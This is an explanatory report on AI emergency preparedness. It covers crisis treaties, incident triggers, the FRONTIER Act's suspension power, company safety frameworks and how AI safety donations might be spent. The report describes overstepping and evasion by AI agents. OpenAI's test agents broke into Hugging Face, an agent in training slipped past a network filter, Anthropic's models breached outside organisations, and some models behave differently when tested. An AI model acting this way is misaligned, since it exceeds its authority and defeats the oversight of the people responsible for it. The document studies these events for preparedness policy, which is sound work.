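Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that decision-makers in a crisis have too little time to negotiate from scratch, and that crises usually speed up existing plans rather than produce new ones. It therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" strategies, such as treaties that governments draft in calm periods and keep until they need them.

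One example of a measure drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of gases used for cooling. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it, and once they did, they could adopt an agreement fairly quickly. This shows that a draft can still be useful after a long wait. The case is weaker evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster forced the decision and negotiators still had time to adjust the text.

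Chatham House sets three conditions for such a strategy. Governments have to settle its core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and how they will handle enforcement. The rest should be modular, so they can fit it to the crisis and amend it later. The people who carry it out should be ready to use existing enforcement bodies.

The first two conditions conflict unless the draft says exactly which parts may change. European regulators did this with pandemic flu vaccines by approving everything except the strain. An AI agreement could fix the duty to report an incident and the power to inspect, but leave open which kinds of model it covers.

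Chatham House also suggests that governments could draft an agreement now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the cost, until it takes effect. That makes it easier to begin, but it postpones the worst arguments until the crisis, as the American planning law of 1931 did. More practically, Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House admits that whether anyone uses the drafts will still depend on political will at the time.

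Contributors to online AI safety forums have proposed a smaller measure, a playbook for the day after a warning shot. They fear that the public will demand action and politicians will pick a policy that sounds good but does harm. One example is a law that limits the release of AI systems but lets companies keep training stronger ones in private. Others think such a law would help, because companies that can't sell their systems will attract less investment. Critics of the law reply that outsiders would see less of what the companies are building, and that everyone would lose the chance to learn from weaker systems in ordinary use.

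This disagreement is a good argument for starting early. If people with similar aims can't agree before an emergency on whether a measure helps, a legislature is unlikely to work it out during one. But the disagreement also means a playbook could easily contain a harmful policy that nobody has properly vetted.

### How ready the measures are

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills with emergency measures for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the federal government block unsafe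 models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Other powers already exist in law but have little to do with AI. The federal government can restrict exports on national security grounds. Many state governors can declare an emergency after any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in October 2026.

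| Stage | Examples in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Day-after playbook, international rapid-response teams | A text, and a body to apply it |
| Draft text | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | A vote, then staff and detailed rules |
| Authorised power | Export controls, governors' emergency powers | Rules for using them on an AI model |
| Exercised procedure | Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis | Practice by the officials who would decide |

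The two middle rows cover bills and existing powers. Nobody can use the bills yet, although they describe AI in detail. Officials could use the existing powers immediately, but legislators wrote them with matters such as weapons parts and floods in mind.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and to advise Congress. This could prevent some confusion, although a caucus has no power to stop a model.

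### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Flood thresholds can be based on decades of river gauge readings, but there have been very few serious AI incidents from which to set a threshold. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where people fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and which warning signs are best.

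Detection depends mostly on companies, which test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A model may behave differently in tests than in use, and outsiders check few of the results. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. A late trigger could therefore be worthless, unlike road repairs, which are still useful if they come six months late.

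*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* is the most direct attempt to design a trigger and see whether it works. In it, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) arranged eight criteria in a flowchart that ends in one of three results: escalate the incident to an international response, send an alert, or discard it. The first two criteria filter out incidents that AI did not cause or that existing rules exclude, such as military uses. The third escalates three kinds of incident at once, whether or not anybody has come to harm:

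- a model gives help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- somebody copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's control;
- the developer loses control of the model.

The remaining criteria are for grouping related incidents, rating the harm, and determining whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

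Gomez and colleagues then ran ten incidents through the flowchart. Five led to escalation, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. Two other results were less reassuring, as the only loss-of-control incident led to just an alert and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded.

They also found reasons current laws will miss emergencies. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only after it causes death, injury or property damage. A thief might not use the weights for months, and the developer would probably never see the harm. Public health rules are stricter, since the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

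Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have looked like an emergency. European banking rules avoid this problem by counting computer failures with the same cause together. Other harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, have no clear start or end. A trigger for these harms would always be met, as the trigger for Sweden's investment funds was in the 1970s. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when the rate of harm changes abnormally.

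This is useful work, but the flowchart's designers also judged its performance, and ten chosen incidents can't show how often it would raise a false alarm among thousands of ordinary ones. Basis risk, the chance that a trigger doesn't match the actual harm, is high for any rare shock. An AI trigger that acts before harm occurs should therefore begin with a minor step, such as a demand for the company's records, and leave suspension until a second check.

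### Preparing abilities instead of scenarios

A government could also prepare actions that would help in many different emergencies, much as a council might approve road resurfacing without naming a street. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose these actions in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Their main cautionary example is Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for how Covid-19 spread.

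The scenarios cover four kinds of threat: AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the concentration of power. Within each kind, they vary by three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. That gives eight combinations for each threat, or 32 scenarios in all if each combination has one. The aim is to cover very different futures without guessing which is most likely.

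Each capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others, each from 1 to 3. A government can pick a rule for interpreting the scores. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability counts in each scenario where it would do at least moderate good and no more than moderate harm.

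In a pilot, getting institutions to act and coordinating with other countries ranked highest under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, getting institutions to act qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32%. A government that followed only the no-regret rule might therefore be well prepared to make decisions and coordinate but unable to turn a model off.

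The pilot also suggests that loss of control would be unusually hard to prepare for. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so a single gap would ruin the response. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right, its chance of getting them all right would be only 28% (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). At 95% each, it would be 54%. Perfecting one measure would barely help while the others remained weak.

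These results are very provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and say the rankings are tentative. The questions are probably more useful than the scores. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order the computer company to shut them down? Officials could go through these questions in an afternoon, and would learn something even if none of them knew the answers.

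### Company frameworks as reserves

AI companies' safety frameworks look more like a complete reserve. They contain if-then commitments, under which the company applies stated protections to a model or limits its use if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Higher levels bring stricter measures, and nobody has to predict when a model will reach each one. A company could also promise to move computing power to safety research when a model reaches a certain level (see "Money and compute held back for AI safety research").

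The weakness is that the same company writes the rules, takes the measurements and decides whether to obey. Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ considerably between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint. For example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

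The argument for the change is reasonable, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from companies that may be less careful. Anthropic had agreed on a trigger and a measure beforehand, then withdrew both before they required much sacrifice. The main loss was trust, since other companies' promises now look easier to withdraw too. As with Pennsylvania's public works fund, the institution that made the promise could cancel it.

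### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted without a prepared measure in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to a smaller group of users. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported.

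Export-control law already gave the Commerce Department the authority to act, and a presidential order of 2 June had set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan. But the vetting scheme was ten days old, and the government's action was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

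Officials seem to have improvised the rest. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, and that Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in hacking, and it called the problem narrow. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

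Customers therefore lost both models for at least 18 days. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software faced interruptions and had to search for every tool that relied on it. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, possibly including people who could have helped fix the flaw.

If the flaw was dangerous, the government was right to act within hours, though outsiders can't judge that without the evidence. The order's scope is easier to criticise. If the worry was that people would use Fable 5 for hacking, nationality was a poor criterion, because an American could exploit the same flaw. A prepared order might have blocked only the hacking functions, or given Anthropic a few days to repair the safeguard. This is only one case, and the government may have had secret reasons, but time pressure seems to have made the measure worse.

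### The pauses after Hugging Face

A month later, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Even a well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it needed to use it.

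OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, better. Its Preparedness Framework already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is probably the year's best example of a prepared measure working, because OpenAI had set the threshold in advance and acted before it had proof. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the level and began releasing a restricted version two days later.

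The pauses in training look more improvised. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of OpenAI's training to prepare models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported the halt under the title *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which suggests that the old rules had not covered such a case. In September an agent in training slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a weak release rule because the company decides what counts as confident.

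On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external hacking evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and moved engineers from other work. Anthropic apparently chose these steps after it found the breaches. The steps caused delays and also hurt safety, because halting the evaluations cut off information about what the models could do.

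Still, both companies voluntarily gave up weeks of valuable work within six months of Anthropic dropping its pledge. A company may pause without having promised to, at least when the danger is embarrassing and the pause is short. The summer's pauses are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause that let a rival get ahead, which is the situation the pledge was meant for.

### The FRONTIER Act's suspension power

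The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation with a written procedure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

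If such a risk is present or impending, the secretary of commerce may issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Unless there is no time, the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it based on a new finding. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Fines run up to $10 million per violation per day.

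The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) allows an order to apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, and the order also covers modified copies of the model. The order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. These rules would have made the June order much easier to understand, and perhaps much narrower.

The bill also includes smaller steps that could come before a suspension, as phone calls came before payments in Bangladesh. Companies would report critical safety incidents, and an official could then order an extra assessment of the largest developers. Each of those developers would have an independent verifier who could access its records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would be a reportable incident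 even before it did any harm, which fixes one fault that Gomez and colleagues found in California's law. But the bill keeps the "single incident" wording, so it could miss harm that builds up from many small incidents.

The larger weakness is that the bill allows the secretary to act but doesn't require it. A secretary who thought AI was too important to the economy could decline to act on a verifier's warning. Chatham House instead recommends emergency powers that activate automatically when stated conditions hold, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse. The procedure also wouldn't be ready when the bill passed, because the government would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and somebody would then have to hire them.

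### Whether ready powers invite misuse

Some people would rather not create emergency powers in advance, because officials who have them may look for an emergency to justify using them. The Cato Institute worries that talk of catastrophe will make emergency powers over AI seem normal before any emergency happens. It is mainly concerned about governors, who in many states can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property once they declare a disaster.

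Covid-19 gives this worry some support. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both limits came after governors had used the powers, which made the debate more partisan than it needed to be.

The Cato Institute proposes four limits, which the next table compares with the June order and the FRONTIER Act.

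| Proposed limit | June export-control order | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| An objective trigger, with independent experts | No published finding | Written finding for a final order, but the secretary can act without a verifier |
| Approval by the legislature, perhaps within 14 days | No vote | Congress receives each order but does not vote on it |
| A fixed duration | None made public; lasted 18 days | 45 days, then 90, with renewal on a fresh finding |
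| A short list of permitted tools | Barred access by nationality | Suspending or restricting a named model |

The June order also supplies the best reply to the objection. Without a prepared power, the government still acted, using a broad power designed for something else and not publishing its reasons. Even Anthropic thinks government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process in law, according to *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), an EIN Presswire press release. The Cato Institute itself wants legislators to set the rules before anyone is tempted to abuse them. So the two sides mostly disagree about how tight the limits should be.

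The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage improvising, but an official could perhaps avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as the general national security grounds in the June order.

The demand for an objective trigger is harder to satisfy. The Cato Institute says a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. But the first evidence of an AI emergency will often be inside the company, and an outside body might need days to confirm it. The institute says none of its limits would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours. That works if the law allows a very short order based on the company's evidence alone and requires an independent finding to extend it. The bill's 45 days look long for such a first step. With a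 14-day limit, the government would have had to win a vote in June or lift the suspension four days sooner.

### Where the bill stands

The House has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with parts for the science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, House member Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Updating a draft after each incident keeps it relevant but also adds more to negotiate.

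In September the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Unpassed bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so she would then have to reintroduce hers.

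Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump prefers to let the industry regulate itself and has resisted anything that could slow it down. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators.

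In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it will be hard for a strong bill to win enough support, but sees signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting might. A law with only those two measures would help the government find out about an emergency and give companies a way to stop their models. It would not settle who can order a company to use its kill switch. Until Congress settles that, an official who wants to stop a model will have to rely on export controls or another general power.

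## Money and compute held back for AI safety research

Two kinds of shock matter to funders of AI safety research. An alarming incident could create a sudden need for research, and a large amount of money could suddenly reach the field before anyone has decided how to use it. The money may well come first, because Anthropic went public in late 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give away a large part of their shares.

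Vetted research projects would give donors something worth funding when the money arrives and researchers work they could start in an emergency.

### The money from Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. The company has set aside 5% of its stock for a new Public Benefit Fund, and it adds shares of its own when employees give shares to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports the technology site TechCrunch's estimates for everything except the founders' pledge.

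| Who gives | Estimated value | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112 billion | Charities the founders choose |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Work that spreads the benefits of AI |
| Company, matching staff gifts | $53 billion | Charities the staff choose |
| Staff | $23 billion | Charities the staff choose |

The founders' figure uses the offering price of $83 a share, while the estimate for the fund uses a later price of about $95. If the four promises don't overlap, they total roughly 18% of the company's shares. *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report published by Dagens PS before the offering, gives a similar figure, 20%, and says the fund may not pay for political donations or lobbying.

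AI safety will get only part of this money. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and many employees care about global health or animal welfare. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the staff money would go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good.

The money will also arrive slowly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will probably put them in donor-advised funds, accounts where a donor gives up the money at once but can recommend grants years later. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

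Charities therefore have some months of warning, more than most shocks allow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has used the time to look for what would limit its growth. Its recipients need mobile phones, so it found investors to pay for a larger supply. This preparation is sensible, since thousands of households could not be paid in the 2020 flood in Bangladesh because they lacked working mobile accounts. An AI safety group could look for what would limit its own growth, which might be a lack of experienced managers or access to chips.

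### How much the field can use

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can use in a given time before the quality of what it funds drops sharply. One researcher estimated before the offering that donors had almost $100 billion for AI safety, mostly in Anthropic shares, while the field's non-profits used about $1 billion a year. The researcher also knew of someone else's estimate that donors had $40 billion.

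The researcher also thought that the field had already funded its best opportunities, that the next grant would be several times worse than the average one, and that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the last dollar spent. The next table shows what would happen if every further doubling also halved that value.

| Yearly spending | Value of the last dollar, compared with now | What the extra spending achieves, in dollars at their present value |
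|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | None |
| $2 billion | 50% | $0.7 billion, from an extra $1 billion |
| $4 billion | 25% | $1.4 billion, from an extra $3 billion |
| $8 billion | 13% | $2.1 billion, from an extra $7 billion |
| $32 billion | 3% | $3.5 billion, from an extra $31 billion |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the first (ln 2 ≈ 0.7). On these figures, rushed spending is very wasteful. If donors raised spending to $32 billion for a single year, they would get $3.5 billion worth of extra research. Raising it to $4 billion for eight years would get them $11 billion worth and cost $7 billion less. The table extends one person's guess about one doubling, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern suggests it is better to start early and increase spending steadily.

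The researcher believed that a good investor could expect to more than double the unspent money every year. At that rate, about $2 billion invested today would fund eight years of grants at $1 billion a year (1 + ½ + ¼ + … ≈ 2). At a more ordinary return of 10%, it would take $5.9 billion. That is still a small part of $100 billion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the optimistic return. The researcher thought there was about 30 times as much money as existing kinds of safety organisation could use.

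Donors therefore need something new to buy, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. If AI systems can do safety research, a foundation could spend billions on computing without hiring thousands of people.

### Whether to save or spend

In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI can do safety research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charity funding platform Manifund, reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill has a large donor giving about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund would give 30–50%.

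Five percent of $100 billion over three years is about $1.7 billion a year. That is more than the field uses now, so MacAskill's share would still let the field grow, even though it sounds small. Manifund's share comes to between $10 billion and $17 billion a year, far more than safety organisations could absorb on the estimate above. Manifund would presumably spend much of it elsewhere, since its examples include American elections.

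**Investment returns.** MacAskill and Davidson expect investments in AI to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and think the market has not yet priced this in. A Manifund reader objected that anyone who could reliably pick such investments should start a trading firm. Manifund accepts that returns could be high, but points out that future donors already own the same shares. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion now and supply half of the year's philanthropy, or wait until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion. By then other donors would have $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share would be 1%.

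Manifund's calculation treats all giving as one pool, but a safety researcher cares only about the money that reaches safety research. If 1% of that later trillion went to AI safety, other donors would supply $10 billion. The patient donor would again provide half of the field's money, so under the logarithmic pattern in the table, waiting would do as much good as giving now. If 10% went to AI safety, other donors would supply $100 billion, the patient donor's share would fall to 9%, and waiting would be much worse. So much of the argument about returns depends on what Anthropic's staff and other newly rich donors choose to fund, which nobody knows yet.

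MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI workers would remove the hiring problem that makes organisations hard to expand. This would flatten the steep decline in the table and be a strong reason to save. They also expect prices to shift so much that donors who adapt faster than big institutions could find extraordinary bargains.

Manifund replies that AI can already do many useful tasks, and that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems so they can solve alignment (making AI do what people intend) looks a lot like letting AI take over. The worry is fair, because donors would have to trust the AI systems before anyone had finished the research that might justify that trust. The problem is smaller for research whose results people can check without trusting whoever produced them.

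A foundation that waits to buy computing power may not find it cheap. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies would want every available chip for their own research, and the foundation would have to outbid them.

MacAskill and Davidson don't think donors need to spend everything before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, disagrees in a reaction quoted under a forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argues that by then either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be abundant.

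Another commenter traced the disagreement to different views of the future. MacAskill thinks that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so improving those futures may matter more than preventing extinction. Someone who agrees has good reason to save money for the period when people decide what to do with very powerful AI, while someone who mainly fears extinction should spend before then.

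Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. METR, using a simple forecast, projects that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. If the company leaders are right, Anthropic's staff will have little more than a year between getting access to their shares and the full automation of AI research, the event they are supposed to save for.

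MacAskill worries that his whole argument could fail if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that people can only learn one after another. Manifund thinks it does. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors need practice at judging results. A forum commenter mentioned two other slow projects, building pilot factories and growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Even if AI planned both very well, the crops would still need a season to grow.

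This seems to be the best reason for large donors to spend more than 5%. The public works programmes in "Whether ready-to-build public works started on time" had a similar limit. Finished plans made construction start sooner but did little to make it finish sooner.

MacAskill and Davidson also warn that overspending now could attract grifters and distort the field, and that donors who save for years may come to care about other things. To guard against that change in donors' priorities, they suggest that donors irrevocably give their money to independent foundations whose constitutions fix its purpose. This would also protect a reserve from the raids described in "What a reserve costs and when it is worth it".

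They find the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, who can still fund good projects without reducing how much good the next dollar does. *We need unhobbled donors*, a forum essay, similarly argues that because large-scale funding will arrive slowly and unevenly, donors who can act quickly should start the neglected projects that very large funders will overlook.

Money spent quickly can still be spent hastily. Manifund suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme and buying Hampshire College, then jokes, "I spent a few hundred million dollars in 5 seconds." The joke is a little unfortunate, because a target of 30–50% by a fixed date could make foundations rush their spending, much as federal agencies do before their fiscal year ends on 30 September, and Manifund would be one of the recipients.

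### Spending now in order to spend faster later

MacAskill and Manifund agree on more than their percentages suggest. Besides ordinary giving and investing to give more later, MacAskill describes a third option, which is to spend now on things that will let donors give more money, more quickly and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks this will often look best. Manifund broadly agrees, but thinks ordinary giving has much the same effect because it creates the organisations that will later need to grow.

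An institution builds a reserve of vetted projects by paying for preparation in advance. Suppose AI research is most valuable during a 12-month period, and an unprepared foundation needs nine of those months to choose methods, hire engineers, test the results and sign computing contracts. That leaves three months for research. If the foundation does eight months of that preparation beforehand, it has 11 months for research, nearly four times as much. If it had only made its money grow, it could buy more computing, but it would still have only three months to use it.

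The comparison overstates the value of preparation, because some of the work would go out of date. It also shows why the percentages are a poor guide to readiness. A donor who spends 5%, mostly on preparation, might well be readier than one who spends 40%, mostly on ordinary grants and political campaigns. MacAskill and Davidson name fields they would like to speed up, including biodefence, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A foundation would have to turn these subject areas into specific projects before it had a reserve.

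### A model of spending before and after an alarm

In 2022 two researchers built a mathematical model of the same choice. In it, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much on influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

Spending on research or influence adds to a stock of each, with diminishing returns. The stocks can lose value over time, as when a research result becomes irrelevant to newer systems, and influence gets more expensive as competitors enter the field. The two stocks determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder tries to maximise the sum of p(t) × g(t) over all years, where p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t and g(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives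 then. Later years count for slightly less because another catastrophe might come first.

The best schedule usually spent between 5% and 35% of the money each year during the 2020s, with the highest rate when AGI was expected early and the safety problem was hard. The researchers estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. With AGI expected around 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 2% on research and 2% on influence, but it did less than 2% better with AGI expected around 2050 and a hard problem.

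The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a signal after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and spends all remaining funds before that date. This alarm works like the trigger for a reserve. But the main results assume that the funder spends nothing after the alarm. Ruling out useful spending at that point favors spending earlier, so these results can't show that MacAskill is wrong to save for that moment.

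An economist who reviewed the model thought it was on the right track for a single funder, but had two serious criticisms. One was that the choice of units for money can change the model's answer, which it should never do. Suppose spending x before the alarm achieves x^0.5, and spending it afterwards achieves x^0.25. If $100 million is counted in millions, x is 100, the results are 10 and 3.2, and early spending looks three times better. If it is counted in billions, x is 0.1, the results are 0.32 and 0.56, and late spending looks better.

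The researchers replied that the error did not affect their main results, which left out spending after the alarm. They planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiply the later result by a constant k. Later spending would then be k times as effective, whatever unit is used. This fixes the mathematics, but someone still has to guess k. MacAskill's view of AI labour amounts to a belief that k is large.

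The economist also objected that when there are several funders, each responds to what the others do. This objection matters more now than it did in 2022, because Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, many of whom will soon have money to give. If each of them expects the founders to pay for safety research, they may all hold back, much as American towns put off building in 1976 while they waited for federal grants. Donors could avoid some of this by telling each other what they plan to fund.

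Readers also objected that the model assumes an endless supply of projects that are at least slightly useful, so more spending always helps a little. But the next project may do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for extravagance. In that case a funder should leave money unspent, as Haughwout's plan does when the remaining road projects fall below its minimum standard.

### The FTX Future Fund

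The model included interest rates but not the chance that the funder would lose its money. The FTX Foundation, one of the large funders the researchers had in mind, lost its money within the year.

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and aimed to give at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. To move quickly, it gave budgets to "regrantors", outside experts who could recommend grants. Fast Grants had also relied on experts in their field, but the Future Fund covered far more kinds of work.

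The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Staff at the FTX Future Fund resigned, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some charities later returned money to help repay the exchange's customers and other creditors.

The funder's collapse is weak evidence against fast giving. The missing check was on where the money came from, and spending two years on each application would not have prevented or delayed the collapse. Whether the projects were good is a separate question, which is harder to answer because many lost their funding in the collapse before they could show results.

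It is much better evidence on how to hold a reserve's money. Donors may fail to pay grants they have promised, so they should transfer the money for reserved projects before an emergency. Researchers also need more than one donor. The head of an animal welfare charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

AI safety could again depend heavily on the fortunes of one company, although Anthropic is a real business with enormous revenue and nothing suggests a similar fraud. An AI disaster that created an urgent need for research might also make investors sell AI shares, so a reserve held in those shares could lose half its value in the week it was needed. A foundation with $10 billion in shares could protect itself fairly cheaply by selling $100 million of them and keeping the cash for its reserved projects. Even if the shares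 then grew tenfold, it would have only about 1% less than if it had kept them all.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

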